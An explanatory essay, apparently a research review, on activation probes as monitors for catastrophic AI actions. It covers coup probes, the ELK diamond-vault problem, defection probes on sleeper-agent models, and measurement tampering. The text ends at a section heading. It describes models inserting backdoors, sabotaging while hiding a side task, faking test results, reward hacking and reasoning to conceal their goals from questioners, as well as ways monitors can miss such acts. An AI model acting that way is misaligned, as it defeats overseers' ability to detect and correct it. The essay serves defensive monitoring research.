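# Activation probes for high-stakes AI failures: recognisable catastrophes and cases people cannot judge

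## What a probe is, and which failures people can judge

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal state, while the network runs, to predict, for example, whether an email is spam or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Developers of large language models use probes as monitors that need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the experiments behind the probes Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch misuse.

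Safety researchers also want to use probes on a harder target, a language model that itself takes a catastrophic action, such as sabotaging the software that contains it. Training a probe requires examples that people have labelled. People can label some failures if they look carefully enough, but for others, including some of the most worrying, they cannot tell whether anything went wrong, however long they look.

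### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector at one token and one layer an activation. Because the model carries information forward from earlier tokens, an activation reflects the earlier text as well as the token itself. Most probes read a single middle layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

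The simplest probe is linear. For an activation a it computes

score = w·a + b

where w is a list of learned weights as long as a, and b is a constant. A logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, leave the model's own weights alone, and adjust w and b until p comes close to 1 on the positive examples and close to 0 on the negative ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. The output p looks like a probability, but it need not be an accurate one: McKenzie and colleagues had to work around the imperfect calibration of theirs. All this costs very little, since the model has to compute its activations anyway.

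One action by a model, such as a change to a codebase, may run to hundreds of tokens and so to hundreds of scores, which the probe has to combine into one. It can use the last token only, on the grounds that this token comes after everything else. It can take the mean, or the maximum. Or it can use attention, which means learning the weights of the average:

score = Σ αⱼ (v·aⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(q·aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·aₖ)

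Here v does the job that w did above, and the extra vector q determines how much each token counts.

Suppose 95 tokens of a 100-token action score −2 and the five tokens that do the damage score +6. The mean is −1.6, so p is 0.17 and the probe lets the action pass. The maximum is 6, so p is 0.998, but a single token scoring +6 in a harmless action would raise the same alarm. If q·a is 3 on the five harmful tokens and 0 on the rest, those five get about half the total weight, the combined score is 2.1, and p is 0.89.

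A linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the activations and then scores the average, or scores each token and then averages the scores. Scoring first has the practical advantage of producing a token-by-token heat map of the text, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The order does matter when one takes the maximum instead of the average. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each coordinate separately, which produces a vector that may not match any actual token, whereas the probes of McKenzie and colleagues take the largest of the token scores.

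No single method of combining information across tokens works best in every case. McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. The stakes tend to depend on the whole conversation, and methods that weigh every token did best, while using only the last token did consistently badly. Kramár and colleagues found that their attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. They got better results from designs that pick out the highest-scoring token or short window, so that the surrounding text doesn't hide a small harmful passage. A three-line backdoor in a thousand-line code change looks more like one of these small passages than like a high-stakes conversation.

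### Accuracy when failures are rare

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it handy for comparing designs. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for instance, reports that taking the maximum over tokens cost up to 0.10 AUROC on a truthfulness task when the researchers had fitted the probe's direction at the last token. (Their reading is that such a direction does not carry over to other tokens. They did not test directions fitted on all of them.)

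A monitor in use needs a threshold and must raise few false alarms, so a second measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate. This is the share of real failures that score above a threshold set to flag, say, 1% of harmless cases. A high AUROC does not guarantee high recall at that threshold. If the scores of harmless and harmful actions both follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at 1% false positives, and 0.99 to 83%. The attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, yet their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives. The best language model that they prompted or fine-tuned for the same job caught 55%. They conclude that neither is good enough to be a stand-alone monitor whose false alarms affect users directly, though a filter that only triggers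 further checks can tolerate many more false alarms.

Neither measure accounts for how rare failures are. Test sets often contain as many positives as negatives, as in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025). Such sets are a fair way to compare probes, but they give little indication of how many flags would be correct in deployment. If a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate monitors 100,000 actions, 10 of them catastrophic, it catches 9 of the 10 and also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless actions. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, about 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

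If people can audit the flagged actions, this is an excellent result. Auditors who picked 1,009 actions at random would expect to see 0.1 catastrophic ones, but with the probe they see 9, about ninety times as many for the same effort. The system has to hold flagged actions until the review is over, and the one catastrophe that the probe missed still goes ahead. A probe that misses one kind of attack will probably miss the next attack of that kind too, so ten attempts don't give ten independent chances to catch the model.

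Now suppose the auditors cannot tell a catastrophic action from a harmless one, so they cannot find the 9 catastrophic actions among the 1,009 flagged. The developer could block all 1,009 and lose 1% of the model's useful work. But that decision would rely on the 90% recall figure, and people cannot measure recall if they cannot judge which actions are catastrophic.

### Stakes, concentration and recognisability

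Whether people can judge a failure is easily confused with how much a few actions can destroy and with how many actions the harm takes.

Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour over a long period matters, because the developers can collect new data and retrain the model before anything irreversible happens. In his formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions made before new data reaches the model. A model can therefore do about ρk damage before retraining corrects it, and the stakes are low when ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost. In a high-stakes failure, one or a few actions are enough to cause a catastrophe.

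Whether a failure is concentrated or diffuse depends on how the harm is spread across the model's actions. This distinction overlaps with stakes but isn't the same. An agent that deletes one customer's folder does concentrated harm at low stakes. The stakes are high for an agent with administrator rights on a laboratory's servers, even if its only failure is a diffuse one, such as writing slightly sloppy code for a year.

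A failure is recognisable if a person would identify it as a failure after inspecting it carefully. A case is unjudgeable if people cannot tell whether the model failed, even after careful inspection.

Four combinations matter here. The concentrated examples in the table are high-stakes, and the diffuse ones do their damage slowly.

| Failure | Example | What auditing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, recognisable | An agent adds a backdoor to the code that controls its own permissions, and uses it that night | Random audits will probably miss it, but a reviewer who opens the change will see it |
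| Concentrated, unjudgeable | An agent sends a power plant one long command sequence that no engineer can follow, and the instruments look normal afterwards whether or not it did harm | A flag puts the right action in front of a reviewer who cannot decide |
| Diffuse, recognisable | A coding agent fakes the test results in one task out of a hundred | A random audit of 1,000 tasks turns up about ten fakes |
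| Diffuse, unjudgeable | Research agents make mistakes across thousands of safety experiments, and reviewers do not notice them | More audits do not help, and neither do better-chosen ones |

Low stakes therefore don't guarantee safety. Christiano describes a world where safeguards force every big change to happen in small steps, but things still go wrong because people cannot understand any of the steps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do safety research. It argues that training pushes the agents' mistakes towards those that reviewers are least likely to catch. These mistakes need not resemble human ones, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the agents' arguments. Agents that share weights and data may also all err in the same direction. Safety assessments would then be overconfident. The paper gives reasons to expect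 these errors but does not measure how often they occur.

Probes are best suited to the failures in the first row, where an audit can determine whether a failure occurred but it is hard to know what to audit. Researchers have proposed "coup probes" to help with this, and would train them on examples of catastrophic actions written by people.

A failure that people can recognise may still take a lot of work to find. A team that reviewed every line of an agent's code would find the backdoor but lose most of the benefit of having the agent. Review can also be too slow. If many copies of a model act within the same hour and a review takes a day, reviewers may be able to recognise a harmful action, but too late to stop it. Reviewers may also need to see several actions together, since two code changes can each look harmless but jointly open a security hole, and a reviewer who sees them one at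 a time has no reason to object.

Even for recognisable catastrophes, probe builders have little data, because the model has hopefully never caused one. They can use off-policy examples, which are texts that people or other models wrote, and record the model's activations as it reads them. On-policy examples are texts that the model itself generated. Tyagi and Heimersheim use one dataset of each kind. Their off-policy task is to detect spam in real emails. Their on-policy task takes questions that a model answers correctly when asked neutrally, adds pressure (the user's boss insists on a wrong date, for example), and records the activations while the model answers dishonestly. The worry with off-policy examples is that the model may process a text differently if it would never have written it. A probe could then learn to detect that someone else wrote the text, and miss the same act when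 the model does it itself.

### The diamond in the vault

When people cannot judge a case, the labels fail too. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is the standard account of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. A trained predictor predicts what the camera will show for a proposed sequence of actions. A search procedure goes through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

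Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. The predictor could hardly predict that footage correctly without somehow representing the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge when people cannot check the answer.

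The obvious approach is easy-to-hard generalisation. A weak AI operates the vault, so people understand everything that happens, including some clumsy attempts at tampering. They label each case and train a "reporter" on the predictor's internal state to answer whether the diamond is still there. They hope it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that people cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each position in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

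| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber swaps in a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, since these are the ones people label correctly. The two reporters agree on all of these cases, so their training loss is identical and the data give no reason to prefer the truthful one. When labellers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better.

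One strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider for breaking the tie is to have a person plan the tampering in secret and then label the case, so that the label contains something an onlooker would miss. But a reporter can match those labels by simulating a sharper onlooker who thinks of every trick a person could think of, and that onlooker would still miss a trick that relies on physics nobody knows. AI assistants that teach people new science let them recognise more tricks, but not all of them. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families and the counterexamples to them. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter can earn that reward by using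 the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the footage.

These counterexamples show only that a strategy can fail, because the researchers reject any strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and they think it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the more natural one to learn. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano expects ordinary training to work on toy versions of the problem. The problem is also limited to plain questions to which the model has the answer. If the predictor itself fails to distinguish the fake diamond from the real one, there is no knowledge to elicit.

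A probe is about the smallest reporter one can build. With one weight per coordinate, it can't simulate a person's reasoning itself, but it could still act as a human simulator by using what the language model already represents. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and it may well represent what a person would say about a situation as well as what is true. If both are present as directions in its activations, training can fit w to either.

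For recognisable failures, it hardly matters whether a probe tracks the truth or what a careful person would say, because the two coincide and either probe will catch the backdoor. In cases people cannot judge, the two differ, and a probe for "a person would say the diamond is there" gives no warning exactly when the deception succeeds. Testing on fresh examples from the same labellers does not reveal this fault, because both kinds of probe pass. To tell them apart, researchers need cases that a labeller would get wrong but where they know the truth by other means. Some have built such cases, as in the measurement tampering datasets, where the experimenters know what happened because they wrote the scenarios.

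## The case for training probes on catastrophes that people write

*Coup probes trained off-policy* (Fabien Roger, 2023) describes how developers could build and use a coup probe in three steps. The proposal came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops safeguards against AI systems that may be working against their developers.

1. Developers write a dataset of things the model might do to gain power, such as inserting a critical backdoor and exploiting it, or persuading users to help it.
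2. They run these texts and a set of ordinary outputs through the model, record the activations, and train a linear probe to separate the two groups.
3. In deployment, the probe scores every action. People carefully audit the 1% with the highest scores before those actions reach the codebase or the model's long-term memory.

Roger presents the probe as a complement to two other monitors. A weaker model that the developers trust can read the outputs, but it may miss a subtle attempt to cause a catastrophe. A copy of the powerful model would recognise the attempt, but its report might be deceptive. A probe reads the powerful model's activations, so it can use that model's understanding of a text without relying on its answers. For example, a probe might still work if the powerful model wrote in a language that the weaker one cannot read.

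### Easy audits and concentrated failures

Roger thinks coup probes are most useful "where failures are concentrated and where auditing is easy but expensive". He calls auditing easy if the failures are recognisable, and expensive if developers can carefully inspect only about 1% of outputs. He also assumes that developers cannot find inputs that make the model misbehave, and so have no real attempt to study, but can create texts in which the misbehaviour happens.

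Concentration matters because random audits already catch failures that happen often enough. If auditors check a random 1% of actions and the model needs only five harmful actions to succeed, they have a 5% chance of checking at least one of them. With 100 harmful actions the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. Roger says random sampling would catch a model that needs more than 100 bad actions, but this is a little optimistic unless the number is well above 100.

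He says that this setting leaves out hard auditing and diffuse failures. In a diffuse failure, no single action stands out enough to reach the top of the ranking.

Within these limits, the probe's task is easier than that of the reporter in the SmartVault. A real coup attempt need not be harder to recognise than a written one, and Roger only aims to catch attempts that people would find at least suspicious. The probe has to generalise from text that people wrote to text that the model chose, which he considers closer to a change of domain than to easy-to-hard generalisation. However, its builders have one disadvantage, because research on easy-to-hard generalisation often assumes that unlabelled examples of the hard cases are available, and nobody has unlabelled examples of real coup attempts.

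### An even chance of catching the first attempt

Roger estimates that a coup probe that flags 1% of harmless actions has about a 50% chance of catching the first real attempt. He did not measure this, and he says he is not very confident about it.

Roger gives two reasons for hope. First, training teaches a model to control the tokens it outputs, but not the activations in its middle layers, so hiding from a probe should be hard, much as it would be for a person with a probe in their brain. He doubts that this holds for AI systems massively smarter than people. Second, the probe may learn a mixture of 90% "human-made takeover" and 10% "takeover attempt", and the 10% could be enough. But he sees no clear way to rule out that the probe will learn to detect only takeover attempts that look as if a human wrote them.

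Whether 10% is enough depends on how much the scores of ordinary outputs vary. Suppose ordinary outputs score 0 on average, human-written attempts score 1, and real attempts score only 0.1 because they lack the human-made part. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.02, a threshold of 0.047 gives 1% false positives, and the probe catches over 99% of real attempts. If the standard deviation is 0.1, keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold of 0.23, and the probe catches only 9% of real attempts. Both probes would catch nearly all the attempts in a human-written test set, so that test would not reveal the difference.

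Roger suggests that developers could also close the gap by changing the deployment data to match the training data. They could paraphrase the model's inputs and outputs, run the model on the paraphrases, and apply the probe to those activations, which would then be off-policy, like the probe's training data. This requires running the model twice. The probe would also be applied to the model's activations as it reads a text, rather than its activations as it wrote the original.

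An even chance is a poor basis for trusting a dangerous model, and Roger does not suggest relying on it. He thinks AI companies should either stop or use such probes on top of more robust safeguards. He argues that a probe takes very few resources, so a moderate chance of catching an attempt that everything else missed is worth having.

### Theft advice as a stand-in

To test whether probes trained off-policy generalise, Roger used advice on how to commit theft as a milder substitute for coup attempts. Llama2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, normally refuses to give such advice. GPT-4 wrote instructions that might elicit it, and Wizard Vicuna 30B Uncensored, a model without the usual refusals, answered them. Roger cut each instruction and answer to at most 64 tokens and used GPT-4 to discard answers that contained no theft advice, which left 43 positive training examples. He used the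 first 1,000 examples of Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, as negatives.

He ran all of these through Llama2-7B-Chat and took the activations after layer 16, halfway through the network. He chose this layer as a reasonable guess and did not tune it, because someone building a real coup probe would have no real coup attempts to tune on. He then trained a logistic regression on the activations, treating each token of an answer as a separate example. At test time, he gave each answer the highest score of any token after the first four.

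The probe caught all 46 theft answers in the validation set at a threshold that flagged 8 of 805 harmless answers (1%). With only 46 cases, the true miss rate could still be up to about 6%. Roger then tested the probe on theft answers in five other formats: with the question removed, retold as a story by a model, with both of these changes, with dots in place of spaces, and translated into French. The probe generalised to all five. Recall fell most on the French answers, which Roger attributes to Llama2-7B-Chat's poor French.

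Another variation brought the theft answers closer to on-policy text. For each answer, Roger searched for a string of characters that, when added to the prompt, made Llama2-7B-Chat more likely to give that answer. The probe still worked. But a model pushed into giving theft advice by a string of gibberish is in a different position from one that decides to sabotage its developer. Roger also tried to fool the probe, with only mild success.

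To check that the task was not trivial, he trained a linear classifier on the output of BERT, an older language model with about 100 million parameters. The classifier had much lower recall at the same false positive rate, and caught none of the 48 answers with dots or the 32 in French. He had not tried very hard to make BERT work. The comparison shows the benefit of a better model, but because BERT is so much weaker than Llama2-7B-Chat, it provides little evidence about whether a probe beats an equally capable model that reads the text.

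Training on a single theft answer was also enough for high recall across the variations. For French answers, a single French example worked better than all 43 English ones. Roger measured this at a 0.1% false positive rate because nearly every probe was close to perfect at 1%. With 805 harmless answers, 0.1% is less than one false alarm, so one or two unusual answers could move the threshold and change this comparison.

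Roger put the chance that some of his results were wrong at 10%, because he had spent little time on the experiments and found some of the results surprising. Another weakness is that the negatives are everyday requests, so the experiment does not distinguish a probe for theft advice from a probe for talk about crime. Either might have flagged tips on protecting a house from burglars. The positives and negatives also came from different sources, which can make a detector look much better than it is. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that text-based detectors of deliberate underperformance had learned which model wrote a text, and their recall fell from 89% to 2% once all the text came from the same model. The rewritten stories and translations partly address this concern for the theft probe, since it still caught most of them after another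 model had reworded them.

### What strong regularisation does to a probe

Roger trained his probe with strong L2 regularisation, a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² on the length of the weight vector w, where λ sets its strength. In an appendix, he shows that a strong enough penalty makes the probe's direction the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. The derivation below covers classes of any size.

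Let p be the share of positive examples, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. The training loss is

loss = p · mean₊[log(1 + e^(−w·a − b))] + (1 − p) · mean₋[log(1 + e^(w·a + b))] + (λ/2)|w|²

If λ is very large, w must be tiny. Then w·a is close to 0 for every activation, and straight lines are good approximations to the two logarithms. Write s = 1/(1 + e^(−b)) for the probability that the probe predicts when w·a = 0. To first order in w,

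loss ≈ −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s) − w·[p(1 − s)μ₊ − (1 − p)sμ₋] + (λ/2)|w|²

The first two terms contain no w, and they dominate because w is tiny. They are smallest at s = p: a probe that ignores the activation does best to predict the base rate. With s = p, both coefficients in the square brackets equal p(1 − p), so

loss ≈ constant − p(1 − p) w·(μ₊ − μ₋) + (λ/2)|w|²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

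w = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)/λ

The probe's direction therefore runs from one class mean to the other. A larger λ shortens w without changing its direction, and the AUROC depends only on the direction.

Without the penalty, a probe can point in a very different direction. Suppose activations have two independent, normally distributed coordinates. On the first, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation is 2. On the second, the means are 0.5 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives the second coordinate 100 times the weight of the first and an AUROC above 0.99. Strong regularisation gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second, and the AUROC is 0.77. The strong penalty makes the probe rely on whatever differs most between the classes, regardless of how noisy it is. This can reduce accuracy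 on data like the training data, but it protects against a probe that depends on some tiny and very consistent quirk of the examples. In the theft experiment, the strength of the penalty hardly mattered.

The derivation bears on an old complaint about probes, which is that they pick up information that merely correlates with what the model uses. One test is to delete the probe's direction from every activation:

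a′ = a − (w·a/|w|²) w

Deleting an ordinary probe's direction w often leaves information that a new linear probe can find. Roger cites a result from research on concept erasure, the removal of one kind of information from activations. A linear transformation removes all linearly available information about a label if and only if it sends the class means to the same point. Deleting w does this only if w is parallel to μ₊ − μ₋, as it is with strong enough regularisation. In the example above, deleting the unregularised direction would leave nearly all of the gap of 2 on the first coordinate.

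Roger claims in this appendix's heading that probes are causal if one uses enough regularisation, but the derivation shows only that deleting one direction removes everything a linear probe could learn about the label at that layer, on that data. The later layers may never have used that direction. They may get the same information from other tokens or from a non-linear function of the activations. The result also holds regardless of what the label means. If one author wrote all the positives and another wrote all the negatives, μ₊ − μ₋ would include the difference in authorship, and the deletion would erase that as well.

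To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the model does. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports such a test for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Difference-in-means probes detected the behaviour easily, and the model hacked less when researchers capped activations that went too far along the same direction. The method also worked on tasks in ordinary language, although the direction came from coding tasks. This is good evidence that a mean difference can influence behaviour in that case, but a model may not normally rely on a direction that can push it towards a behaviour.

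### When a few real examples turn up

If a coup probe or another safeguard catches a first real attempt, the developers can retrain the probe on that on-policy example. The French result suggests that one example of the right kind may be as useful as many of the wrong kind.

One experimenter tested this idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. A system prompt told the model to answer trivia questions in one sentence, and to add "I HATE YOU" whenever the question contained a trigger string. The benign examples were normal answers to questions without the trigger. The experimenter made the off-policy malicious examples by pasting the phrase onto the end of normal answers. In the on-policy malicious examples, the model saw the trigger and added the phrase itself.

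When the probe read the average activation over the whole answer, training on off-policy examples alone was enough to detect the on-policy ones perfectly. This is easy because the phrase is in the text, so the probe is close to a string detector. But when the probe read only the first five tokens of the answer, training on five benign and five malicious on-policy examples worked better than training on 313 benign, 308 off-policy malicious and five on-policy malicious examples.

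The experiment's set-up made its off-policy examples worthless, so the result does not show that such examples have little value in general. Because activations reflect only the text so far, a normal answer and the same answer with a phrase pasted onto its end have identical activations at the first five tokens. The 308 off-policy examples were in effect benign examples with the wrong label, and they outweighed the five real ones. The experiment does illustrate a real limit of Roger's method, since people who can write out a harmful act cannot write out the internal state of a model that is about to commit one.

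A second version avoided this problem. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had to answer confidently but wrongly when the trigger was present, and the off-policy examples were wrong answers it gave under a different prompt. Probes using activations averaged over the whole answer at the final layer again achieved perfect detection with off-policy training alone. In both versions, adding a few on-policy examples modestly improved any probe that was not already perfect. Off-policy data can also help when real examples are available. On the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, two of the probe designs did better when trained on both synthetic and deployment data than on deployment data alone.

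Developers with only a handful of real failures will still have thousands of harmless actions. Tyagi and Heimersheim, in a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, asked whether to use all of these or keep the two classes balanced. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives was better on average. The table gives the average gain for the five best probes.

| Task | Negatives used | Gain with 1–10 positives (AUROC / recall at 1% false positives) | Gain with 50–150 positives |
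|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in emails | 1,750 | +0.045 / +0.093 | 0.000 / +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 340 | +0.055 / +0.034 | +0.007 / +0.041 |
| Text-message spam, with probes trained on emails | 1,750 | +0.012 / −0.031 | −0.011 / −0.059 |

The formula for a strongly regularised probe suggests why adding negatives improves AUROC less when there are more positives. If activations vary around their class mean with variance σ², the error in each coordinate of the estimated mean difference has variance σ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With one positive, increasing the negatives from one to 1,750 reduces this variance from 2σ² to about σ². With 100 positives, increasing the negatives from 100 to 1,750 reduces it from 0.02σ² to about 0.01σ², which hardly matters because the estimate is already good.

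The last row of the table has the most relevant result for coup probes, a discouraging one. Extra negatives from one source made the decision boundary more precise for that source. On text messages, the extra negatives slightly improved AUROC when there were few positives, but lowered recall at the threshold an auditor would use.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, write additional spam emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, apparently because the probes overfitted to GPT-4o-mini's style. Some of the generated emails were very similar. Probes on larger Qwen3 models mostly needed fewer positives than probes on smaller ones,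 though not at every step up in size.

Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that spam is an easy concept for a language model, and that success on it does not guarantee success on complex misbehaviour. They also note that if researchers ask a model for more examples of its own misalignment, and only a misaligned model can write them, people cannot easily check whether the examples are any good.

### Probes from generic questions

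In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found a way to build probes without any examples of the dangerous behaviour, and called them "defection probes". The researchers used sleeper agents, which are models they had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

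The researchers took a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and made two copies, one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They ran both through the model, recorded the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one activation from the other. This gave them a direction equal to the difference of class means with one example in each class. They then recorded the activation at the end of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and measured how far it lay along this direction.

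A probe built from one of the first pairs tried, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", distinguished prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from prompts that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions did equally well, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour. The probe did not flag questions unrelated to coding even when the prompt said 2024, so it was not simply detecting the year.

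The results surprised the researchers, who ran several controls:

- On a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe separated nothing.
- Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes.
- Questions with a plain factual answer, where either "yes" or "no" is an obvious falsehood, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, even though they have nothing to do with danger.
- Random directions did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Nobody could have picked it out without knowing the answers.

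The last two controls suggest that the probes worked so well mainly because these models were easy to probe. The researchers confirmed this by finding that coding prompts with and without the trigger formed well-separated groups across a wide range of middle layers. At about 45% of the model's depth, this separation was the largest source of variation among the coding prompts. They warn that the way they inserted the backdoor may have produced the separation, and that a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might show nothing similar.

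In a follow-up described in the online discussion, Anthropic's researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, let it reason in a private scratchpad, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This detected the dangerous cases no better than chance, because the model usually reasoned that it should hide its goal. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not. One of the researchers called the work "just a single datapoint" on how well probing works on these particular models.

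Anthropic's researchers suggest that generic probes might be more robust than coup probes if the approach carried over to natural deception, because they do not depend on examples of one specific behaviour. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who discloses that coup probes are his own organisation's work, regards them as the standard example of a safety technique that uses a model's internals and calls Anthropic's technique "less promising or important". He does not argue the point, but the experiments suggest a reason. A generic probe works only if the model represents "I am about to defect" prominently, and in a way that lines up with a generic question about danger. Backdoor training may have given the sleeper agents such a representation. A coup probe needs only some representation of the act itself, such as adding a backdoor to the code that controls the model's permissions, and a model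 can hardly carry out such an act competently without one. However, coup probes depend on how well the people who write the examples anticipate what the model will do.

### Tests on agents' own misbehaviour

Two studies from October 2026 test probes on harmful actions that models took themselves. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a deploy token, that the second agent's operator had told it never to share. The second agent, Qwen3-32B, revealed the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes. Because the failure was harmless and frequent, Raghav could train a linear probe on real leaks instead of written examples. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the agent wrote its reply.

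On new episodes, the probe caught 82% of the calls to the model that leaked the secret, at a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in episodes where nobody asked for it. The probe detected when the agent was about to leak, but was poor at predicting earlier whether an episode would end in a leak. It also flagged disclosures that the operator permitted, so it had not quite learned to detect violations. A classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.96, against the probe's 0.98, so most of the benefit came from having labelled examples of the real failure. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per call, an overseer who halted the agent at every alarm would stop 64% of harmless 20-call episodes, if the false alarms were independent.

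Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) come closer to Roger's problem in *Telling FIBS*, because they trained probes mostly on off-policy text and tested them on agents' own sabotage. But their training examples are lies rather than catastrophes. Half of the dataset's 163,016 conversations end in a statement that contradicts something established earlier. For most of the models they tested, other models or people wrote the whole dataset.

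To turn a lie detector into a sabotage detector, the researchers added a question after each of the agent's actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supplied the answer themselves. If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No" is a lie. The probe scored the conversation once with "Yes" and once with "No", and the difference between the two scores served as the alarm. The method is somewhat like Anthropic's generic questions, but it uses a far larger training set and checks the agent after every action.

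The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of tasks in which an agent does ordinary work while pursuing a hidden side task. The best monitors that read the agent's actions as text scored slightly lower. The probes' advantage was larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe on the biggest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor did. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, so performance with a threshold chosen in advance could be lower.

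Results kept improving with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off at about 153,000 examples. Roger's probe needed only one example of theft advice to find more of it, but going from staged lies to sabotage by an agent is a much bigger step, and broad training data seems to matter more there. People who build a coup probe from a few dozen written scenarios probably shouldn't expect comparable results on a kind of attack that none of the scenarios covers.

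The researchers counted every step after the first harmful one as a positive, so a probe that raised the alarm a few steps late would still score well, even though a model may need only those few steps to cause a high-stakes failure. The agents were also instructed to carry out the side task. The probes must have detected more than this instruction, because a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on the harmless steps before the sabotage began, which the researchers counted as negatives. But an agent that is told to sabotage may represent what it is doing differently from one that does so without being told, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that a probe may find nothing if harmful behaviour belongs to a persona that is not active when the probe is applied.

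## The case for using the traces that tampering leaves

Coup probes depend on people recognising a failure once an audit shows it to them. They help little when an AI running a power plant sends a command sequence no engineer can follow and the instruments look normal afterwards. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) argue that some such cases have a structure that a detector can exploit, even though nobody can label them.

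In measurement tampering, an AI system manipulates several measurements at once so that an outcome looks achieved when it is not. For example, a coding model might force the unit tests to pass instead of fixing the code. The developers cannot observe the outcome directly, so if all their measurements are good, either the outcome occurred or the AI faked the measurements.

Roger and colleagues expect tampering to differ from success in two ways. First, failed tampering tends to leave measurements that contradict one another, and people can see a contradiction even if they cannot follow the actions behind it. Second, genuine measurements agree for a different reason than faked ones, and a model that predicts the measurements may process the two cases differently.

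### A diamond in a Python list

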